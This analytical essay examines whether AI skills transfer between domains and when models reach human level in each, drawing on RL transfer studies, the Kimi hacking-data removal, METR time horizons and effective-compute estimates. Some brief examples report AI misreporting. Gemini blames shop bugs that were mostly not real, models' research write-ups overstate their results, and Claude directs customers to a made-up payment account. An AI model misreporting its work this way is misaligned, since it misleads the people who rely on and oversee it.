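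Some of the most dramatic results are also ambiguous. On a logic puzzle that involves working out, for instance, who lives in which house, a 7-billion-weight model trained on all six domains scored 39%. Three similar models trained mostly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less. The puzzle gives partial credit, so even guessing should earn a few points. Those three models probably often failed to give a usable answer, which is a much smaller weakness than being unable to do the reasoning.

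Improving a model in one domain can also make it worse in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on a competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a test of simple programs fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated bounds on how well models trained in one domain would do in another. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on and improved the bound for general reasoning by 25.9 points. But training on other subjects left performance in mathematics unchanged or slightly worse, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it improved easily. The bound for SQL, a language for querying databases, stayed below 13% accuracy whichever other subject a model had trained on. SQL is very common in public code, so pretraining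 had probably covered it well. If so, training on other subjects may not make a model good at a domain, even one that pretraining covered well.

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by controlling everything their models read. They used small models with 100 million weights and computer-generated arithmetic problems, each written as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The same calculation could appear in either setting. In pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 steps in one setting, but only the simplest problems, with two steps, in the other. The researchers varied how common these two-step problems were. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of every length in both settings.

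When the second setting was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, the models failed to learn to solve problems there through reinforcement learning, even though half of that training took place in the second setting. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even 20-step problems. They had never seen a long problem in that setting during pretraining, so they must have combined a little knowledge of it with reasoning they had practised in the other setting. The invented law exam illustrates the same pattern, in which transfer is large but requires some pretraining coverage of the new domain.

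The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers a model already produces occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. If it succeeds only once in a million, that chance falls to about 0.01%. In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning extended what models could do only when the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. The models had nothing new to learn from problems they could already solve, and they solved much harder ones too rarely to learn from them.

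It is unclear how this applies to a real trade. One per cent of the experiment's pretraining data was about 100 million tokens, and a model might need either that number of tokens about a subject or that share of its data. A great many subjects would probably have 100 million tokens, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. One per cent of that data would be 150 billion tokens, and hardly any profession would have enough. Larger models may also need less. The experiment covered one size of model and only two settings at a time, so its results don't show which of these possibilities is right.

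Patel's argument depends especially on progress spreading from work with checkable answers to work without them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that this transfer is weaker than transfer in the opposite direction. Researchers trained models on either mathematics or ordinary chat requests, and rewarded them through either an automatic check or a second model that judged the quality of each answer. Training on chat requests improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Open-ended answers improved properly only when the second model was the judge, and they improved more when the training requests were more open-ended. With an automatic check, the gains levelled off whatever the requests were.

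The models in this study had 3 to 8 billion weights and gave single short answers, so the result may not hold for large models that reason at length. But the result is evidence against the idea that improving a model's mathematics automatically improves its judgement. It also suggests that some of the benefit attributed to mathematics training would come from almost any reinforcement learning.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

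The largest public experiment of this sort comes from Moonshot, which released the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training to make it less useful to criminals, and also trained a similar version with that material included. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

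The tasks were difficult. They involved recently discovered flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so coverage mattered. But the released model still improved on K3 by nearly 48 points, or 83% of the 57-point gain without the removal. The share is smaller, about 73%, on a logistic scale like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, because percentages flatten near the top of a test.

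Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. The new model presumably retained what K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. Moonshot removed material only from later stages, which were the reinforcement learning tasks and the "mid-training", in which a model predicts further text that developers have selected. The extra training may have helped the model use security knowledge that K3 already had, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments would suggest. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of hacking skill comes from transfer.

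*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot also kept its general programming tasks, which are close to hacking. To fix a program that writes data past the end of its allotted memory, a programmer has to find the flaw and understand what triggers it. An attacker has to find the same flaw, but then exploits it instead of fixing it. Both need to read unfamiliar code, run the program, learn from errors and keep going for hours. The filter may also have missed some security material, and even a small amount can matter a lot.

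Kimi K3's results suggest that skill in programming doesn't automatically make a model good at hacking. K3 was strong on general tests, but it did poorly when British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

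The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven ability may come from what its training material covered. The White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with attacks, so such answers would have taught K3 a lot about programming and very little about hacking. If that is what happened, a gap in training material can leave a gap in ability even in a strong model. K3.1 Pro shows that further training can close much of the gap without material aimed at it.

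The two models provide evidence of transfer between closely related skills, but little about transfer between distant ones. The case for a common ability would be far stronger if Moonshot had removed all programming from the extra training as well, and the model had still gone from 33% to 81% by practising finance and writing.

### Paying for practice in particular industries

Epoch AI treats developers' spending on practice tasks for particular industries as evidence for the contingent explanation of benchmark scores, in which developers have to pay for each skill. These tasks come in training environments, which are simulated workplaces with a way to grade the work. A bookkeeping environment might contain invoices, an accounting program and a check that the model has entered every payment correctly.

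Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning on hundreds of domains at once and built a shared system to check the quality of the environments. It reports consistent gains in every domain. But the model had practised in those domains, so the gains don't show whether it would have improved in a domain left out of training.

Defenders of the pretraining argument can reply that varied practice may produce general skill, as varied text did for GPT-3. A model trained in hundreds of simulated workplaces might learn to find out what a customer wants, pick up unfamiliar software and check its own work.

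Cheng and colleagues' study provides slight evidence that skill learned in some domains carries over to others. A model trained on a mixture of six domains did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Two tests from outside the six domains are more relevant. One measured how well models followed instructions, and the other covered a range of tasks. Among the 32-billion-weight models, the one with varied training scored 34% on the range of tasks, while two models trained mainly on mathematics scored 28% and 29%. It tied with the better of those two on following instructions. The 7-billion-weight model with varied training was not the best on either test. Six domains may be too few to show much, and the competing models also differed in how much they had trained.

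The spending is also compatible with a good deal of transfer. Suppose general training brings a model to 81% on some kind of office work and practice in that work raises it to 90.5%, as with Moonshot's hacking test. Most of the skill would have come from general training, but a customer would see half as many mistakes and might pay well for the difference. Developers may buy environments to make their models reliable enough for professional use, rather than because the models learn nothing from other work.

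But even this version weakens the premise that skill in each domain follows without separate work. If the last steps need practice in the domain, AI could become a passable beginner in almost every domain at once, but a dependable professional only where someone has built practice tasks. Building those tasks might become quick and cheap, particularly if AI does most of it. It would still be hard for work whose results take years to appear, such as raising a child or running a foreign policy, because designers can only build grading for outcomes they know how to simulate.

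## When models reach human level in different domains, and how far apart

Researchers have begun to measure people and models on the same scales, so they can now test the premise that models reach human level in different domains at close to the same time. On the skills compared so far, models seem to reach human level roughly two to four years apart, but all of these scales have serious faults.

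### People and models on four scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, and a model with a higher number should score higher on every benchmark. A single number cannot rank people and models together this way, because average people get nearly full marks on some abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

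In the summer of 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, therefore replaced the single number with four. It treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they were additional models. Roughly, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = c + (1 − c)·σ(a₁·θ₁ + a₂·θ₂ + a₃·θ₃ + a₄·θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the *a*s measure how much the benchmark depends on each. The benchmark's difficulty is *d*, and *c* is the score random guessing would get on average, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The S-shaped curve σ is the same as in the Epoch index.

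The lab did not decide in advance what the four abilities were. It named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most. One ability covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on recent models, so it can't show where AI stands now. These are the results for the other three:

| Ability | Best models in summer 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group of people | Already passed |
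| Long tasks on a computer ("agentic" work) | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

AI had therefore not reached the same human level in all three at once. It had already outscored committees of experts on science tests by the time it matched skilled generalists at agentic work. The version with four abilities was also far better than a version with one at predicting scores that the lab had held back. Benchmarks may rank models in similar orders, but the orders are no longer similar when people are included.

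Much of the spread comes from differences in how well people do on each test. Skilled generalists scored 22% on PhD-level science questions, slightly worse than guessing, so a model needed very little knowledge to beat them. On one multiple-choice chemistry test, people with chemistry doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab thinks the gap reflects models' wide reading more than their scientific ability. On the abstract puzzles, by contrast, a model has to be nearly perfect to match most people.

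The puzzles may also exaggerate how far AI lags behind people, because designers built some of them to be easy for people and hard for AI. Typical mental tasks at work are not chosen that way.

### How far to trust the four scales

The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six for each test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation gave different estimates of ability. The lab got consistent estimates by adding two assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, was probably better than the one before.

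Both assumptions are plausible, but they strongly affect the result. Ordinary people had mostly taken the tests people find easy, and experts had mostly taken the hard ones, so the comparison between the two groups depends heavily on the ordering that the lab imposed.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles but would soon pass every human group at agentic work. The two sets of runs fitted the scores equally well. The forecasts also assume that recent trends continue in a straight line, and the 95% ranges extend several years beyond the central dates.

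The past dates are doubtful too. The lab's scale puts every model since 2023 above all the human groups in science. But experts scored 81% on a set of PhD-level science questions, and in a chart that Toner showed, the best models of autumn 2024 got only about half of such questions right. AI must have passed the experts on that kind of test later than the scale implies. If AI matches experts at abstract puzzles in spring 2027, it will have done so about four years later than in science by the lab's scale, but at most about two and a half years later by the test scores.

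Another problem is that the formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. Many jobs are more like that version, because each relevant ability has to be good enough. AI could therefore reach human level in some jobs later than in any of the separate abilities.

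### Task lengths in different domains

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions and the use of ordinary computer programs. For tests without guessing, the formula is

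chance of success = σ(β·log₂(h/t))

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where METR had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it assumed a β of 0.6, the average for the software tasks. With that value, a model with a two-minute horizon would succeed at 35% of four-minute tasks and 3% of 100-minute tasks.

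Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all between about 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, at roughly two minutes in March 2025, but were growing at a similar rate. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months by a different measure. In the long run, a difference in speed matters more than a difference in starting point. If one domain's horizon doubles every four months and another's every 20, the ratio between them grows about fivefold each year. Driving is partly physical, though, so it may be weak evidence about purely mental work.

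METR warns that these estimates are noisy. The data on computer use came from very few benchmarks, and METR often had to estimate how long the tasks took people. The comparison also omits most of the economy's mental work. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and hardly any of the benchmarks test the skills they require.

### Converting the gap into years

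If two time horizons double equally fast, the delay between them is the number of doublings that separate them multiplied by the doubling time. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with signs that it had shortened to four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months.

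| Doubling time | Delay for a 40-fold gap | Delay for a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 131 days | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 months | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

METR described computer use as about two years behind software. Models reached software tasks of about 100 minutes in early 2025, and if the recent rate of progress held, they would reach that length in computer use some time in 2027.

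The doubling time in this calculation is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times moved by less than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. If the horizons for two domains were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the gap between them would change by a factor of 5.3, equivalent to about ten months.

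Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 software tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for operating a computer, the horizon there could have risen quickly from two minutes to half an hour, and the delay would be shorter than two years.

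A more basic problem is that AI could have the same time horizon in every domain, as METR measures it, and still reach human level at different times, because some jobs involve longer tasks than others. It could replace people at five-minute customer enquiries long before it could replace them at month-long research projects. A working month is about 167 hours, or about 2,000 times as long as five minutes. The horizon would have to double about 11 times to cover that difference, which would take nearly four years at 131 days per doubling. The delay would be shorter if people could split the month-long project into small tasks, though somebody would still have to decide what the tasks were.

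AI performance on real work may also lag behind benchmark performance in the same domain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models and an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those gaps are about five doublings, almost as large as the gap METR found between software and computer use.

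Naam's comparison is less direct than METR's because its extrapolated task lengths come from scores on the Epoch index. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, a criticism Naam responds to. Benchmark designers choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, which requests from colleagues often lack. This kind of gap between benchmarks and real work would delay human level in every domain. It would widen the spread between domains only if some are messier than others, as event planning probably is compared with competition mathematics.

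### Why the profile stays jagged

The gap in computer use partly reflects poor mouse control. OSWorld is a benchmark in which models operate a desktop computer from screenshots, and its designers found that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. Toner gives an example from AI Village, a website on which AI agents pursue goals using their own computers. Google's Gemini sold some T-shirts online, then wrote a blog post about the bugs that had made the shop's buttons unresponsive. Only one of those bugs was real, and Gemini had otherwise been missing the buttons when it clicked.

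Poor clicking may be the last obstacle in several domains, so fixing it could bring models to human level in all of them at once. But poor clicking can't fully explain the gap, because models were also weak on WebArena, a benchmark that gives them the structure of a web page as text.

Other gaps depend on how reliable a system has to be. Work that must withstand hackers or a military enemy, to use Toner's examples, requires more reliability than work in which a colleague can catch mistakes. Under METR's formula, with β at 0.6, the tasks a model completes 99% of the time are about 1/200 as long as those it completes half the time, a difference of 7.7 doublings. AI would therefore become able to do a job that needs 99% reliability about two and three-quarter years after an otherwise identical job that needs only 50%. This assumes that the formula holds at such high success rates, which is uncertain.

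Several small weaknesses can combine when a model runs a business. Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. According to Toner, Claude hesitated when somebody offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, and sometimes told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Most adults would avoid these mistakes, though few know as much science as the same model.

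Toner also expects AI to reach human level at one-to-one conversation long before it does so at work that depends on many relationships. AI can already build a relationship with one person by text. An experienced executive on a video call has to manage a group with conflicting aims and old grievances, and may have spent years gaining the trust of some of its members. Both activities are mental and can happen online, but training text contains much less of the executive's kind of work.

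Performance is also uneven within single fields, so a single date for human level in "AI research" would hide differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. If these tasks take people equally long, the difference is about four doublings by METR's formula, or a year and a half.

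Researchers could report how much a model's abilities vary across domains instead of only an average, which could keep rising while the weakest skills hardly improved. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this variation, or jaggedness, for each model and publishing the model's profile. Repeating these measurements over several years could show whether the gaps are closing.

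### Work that nobody can easily check

The most important gap for the pretraining argument may be between work that a computer can check and work that requires judgement. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress in other work may not have sped up as much. If so, human-level thresholds that once lay two years apart could move further apart, because AI would approach some of them faster than others.

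In November 2026 METR published new results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

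These are only a few tasks, and "useful" is a demanding standard, so a model could improve from hopeless designs to nearly usable ones without METR's staff accepting any more of them. The results show a gap in 2026 but not how fast it is changing.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A widening gap would seem to count against the claim that AI reaches human level everywhere at once. But the gap in performance can grow while the delay between domains stays the same. Suppose AI's time horizon is 100 minutes in one domain and two minutes in another, and both double every four months. After ten doublings, the horizons are about 1,700 hours and 34 hours. The difference has grown from about an hour and a half to more than 1,600 hours, but the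 second domain is still less than two years behind.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to repeatedly measure AI performance on open-ended work against the same human standard. METR's 2025 finding of similar growth rates in software and computer use is some evidence for a constant delay. However, a computer can check tasks like changing a setting or filling in a form, so those results don't show how fast judgement improves.

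In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models a task closer to original research. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

The models could run an experiment, measure how much a training method helped, and try again, so the lack of a grader can't explain why they fell short of the researchers who invented the method. They may have chosen poor ideas to test, or they may have had too few attempts because each experiment takes far longer than checking a line of code.

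This counts somewhat against Patel's route to human level in every domain, which depends on AI soon matching the best people at this kind of measurable research. But a single invention is a small sample, and the human method was a success that people found after trying many other ideas. A typical researcher given the same budget might also have achieved only a fraction of its gain.

Two newer models did better in Epoch AI's test but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method. Their results show that models improved at carrying out an idea or recalling how it worked, but can't show whether they improved at inventing one. To test invention, Epoch AI would need a method that appeared after the models were trained, and would have to keep replacing it as new models learned about it.

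### The effective FLOP gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson tried to estimate how far apart the thresholds are in training compute rather than in dates. He defines the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) as the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily do all mental tasks as well as a professional, divided by the amount needed for AI that can readily do only 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year.

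A gap of 1 would mean that AI became able to do the last 80% of mental work all at once. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, though he considered anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible. He based it on several rough comparisons:

- **Earlier models:** GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which gives 90,000.
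- **Benchmarks:** Trends suggested that language models would master some tests with about 10,000 times less compute than others. Tasks across the economy vary more than these tests do.
- **Brains:** Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Extending this to a brain ten times as large gives about 120 points. A model ten times as large needs perhaps 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about 100.
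- **Length of training tasks:** If some work can be learned from examples that take ten seconds and other work needs examples that take a month, the gap could exceed 100,000.

Davidson also put an upper limit on the gap. He thought that training AI for every mental task would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that 10^27 would not be enough even for 20% of tasks, so the gap had to be smaller than a factor of a billion. The gap could be much smaller if organisations found it hard to automate only part of a job, because AI able to do 20% of the work in practice would then already be nearly able to do the rest.

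In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work objects that progress within one domain doesn't show how far apart different domains are. The document uses Go as an example. The compute needed to get from a weak player to a champion could overstate the gap, because only the best players earn a living at Go, or badly understate it, because that measure leaves out the difference between Go and work that is much harder for AI. AI had already crossed the human range in some domains before it entered the range in others.

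The reviewer prefers a map of mental work on which height shows how hard a task is for AI compared with people. The full spread is the difference between the highest and lowest points, and the height of one hill can't be worked out from the slope of another. On this view, Davidson's most relevant evidence is the comparison between benchmarks, because it at least compares different tasks.

The spread should also be treated as a lower bound, since the benchmarks cover only some cognitive domains. The reviewer thinks Davidson should use the largest lower bound instead of averaging it with smaller ones. If the hardest work needs reinforcement learning that takes another 10,000 times as much compute, the spread could exceed a factor of 100 million. That would matter only if people pay for those tasks. Davidson acknowledges the related problem that comparing brain sizes ignores AI's special strengths,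 which might let fairly limited systems do many tasks.

Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a 100-fold gap. He believed that training AI to do all mental work would take about 3 × 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms, several million times fewer than Davidson's estimate. A lower total makes a smaller gap more likely, because it leaves less room between the hardest tasks and those AI can already do. It does not guarantee a small gap, because AI that is easy to build could still take years to cover the last few kinds of work.

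Converting the gap into a delay requires an estimate of how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's simple calculation, which left out AI's help with research, put growth at about 3.2-fold a year. Aschenbrenner's rates come to about ninefold a year.

| Effective FLOP gap | Growth of 3.2-fold a year | Growth of tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Davidson's low end) | 2 years | 1 year |
| 100 (Kokotajlo) | 4 years | 2 years |
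| 10,000 (Davidson's best guess) | 8 years | 4 years |
| 100 million (Davidson's high end) | 16 years | 8 years |

Growth could accelerate during those years if AI took over part of AI research. Davidson's simulations included this effect and a range of possible gaps, and gave a median delay of about three years.

These delays run from AI that can do a fifth of mental work to AI that can do all of it, so they exclude the spread among the easiest tasks. In the model's code, when the compute gap between those two points is 10,000-fold, the first tasks need about 100 times less compute than the 20% point. The full spread is then a millionfold, which takes six years to cover at tenfold growth a year. AI would become able to do half of all mental work about 1.7 years after the first fifth, and the rest over the following 2.3 years. Nobody has measured where tasks fall in this range. Their positions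 come from a formula that spreads out the easy tasks whenever it spreads out the hard ones, and real tasks need not follow that pattern.

The four-ability scale gives a rough check on the size of the gap for the skills it covers. The delay between science and abstract puzzles is four years on the lab's own scale, and effective compute that grows ninefold a year increases about 6,600-fold in that time. The raw scores allow a delay of two and a half years, in which effective compute increases about 240-fold. Both figures lie between Kokotajlo's estimate and Davidson's. By the reviewer's reasoning, they are closer to a minimum, because neither test includes managing people or caring for patients.

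Effective compute also doesn't capture some advances. The reviewer thought a better way of prompting models, or a new design, might quickly enable AI to do the remaining tasks, much as step-by-step reasoning had given language models an ability that plain prediction lacked. Such an advance would let models reach human level sooner in every domain it helped, without a larger training run. It would narrow the gaps between domains only if it helped most in those furthest behind.
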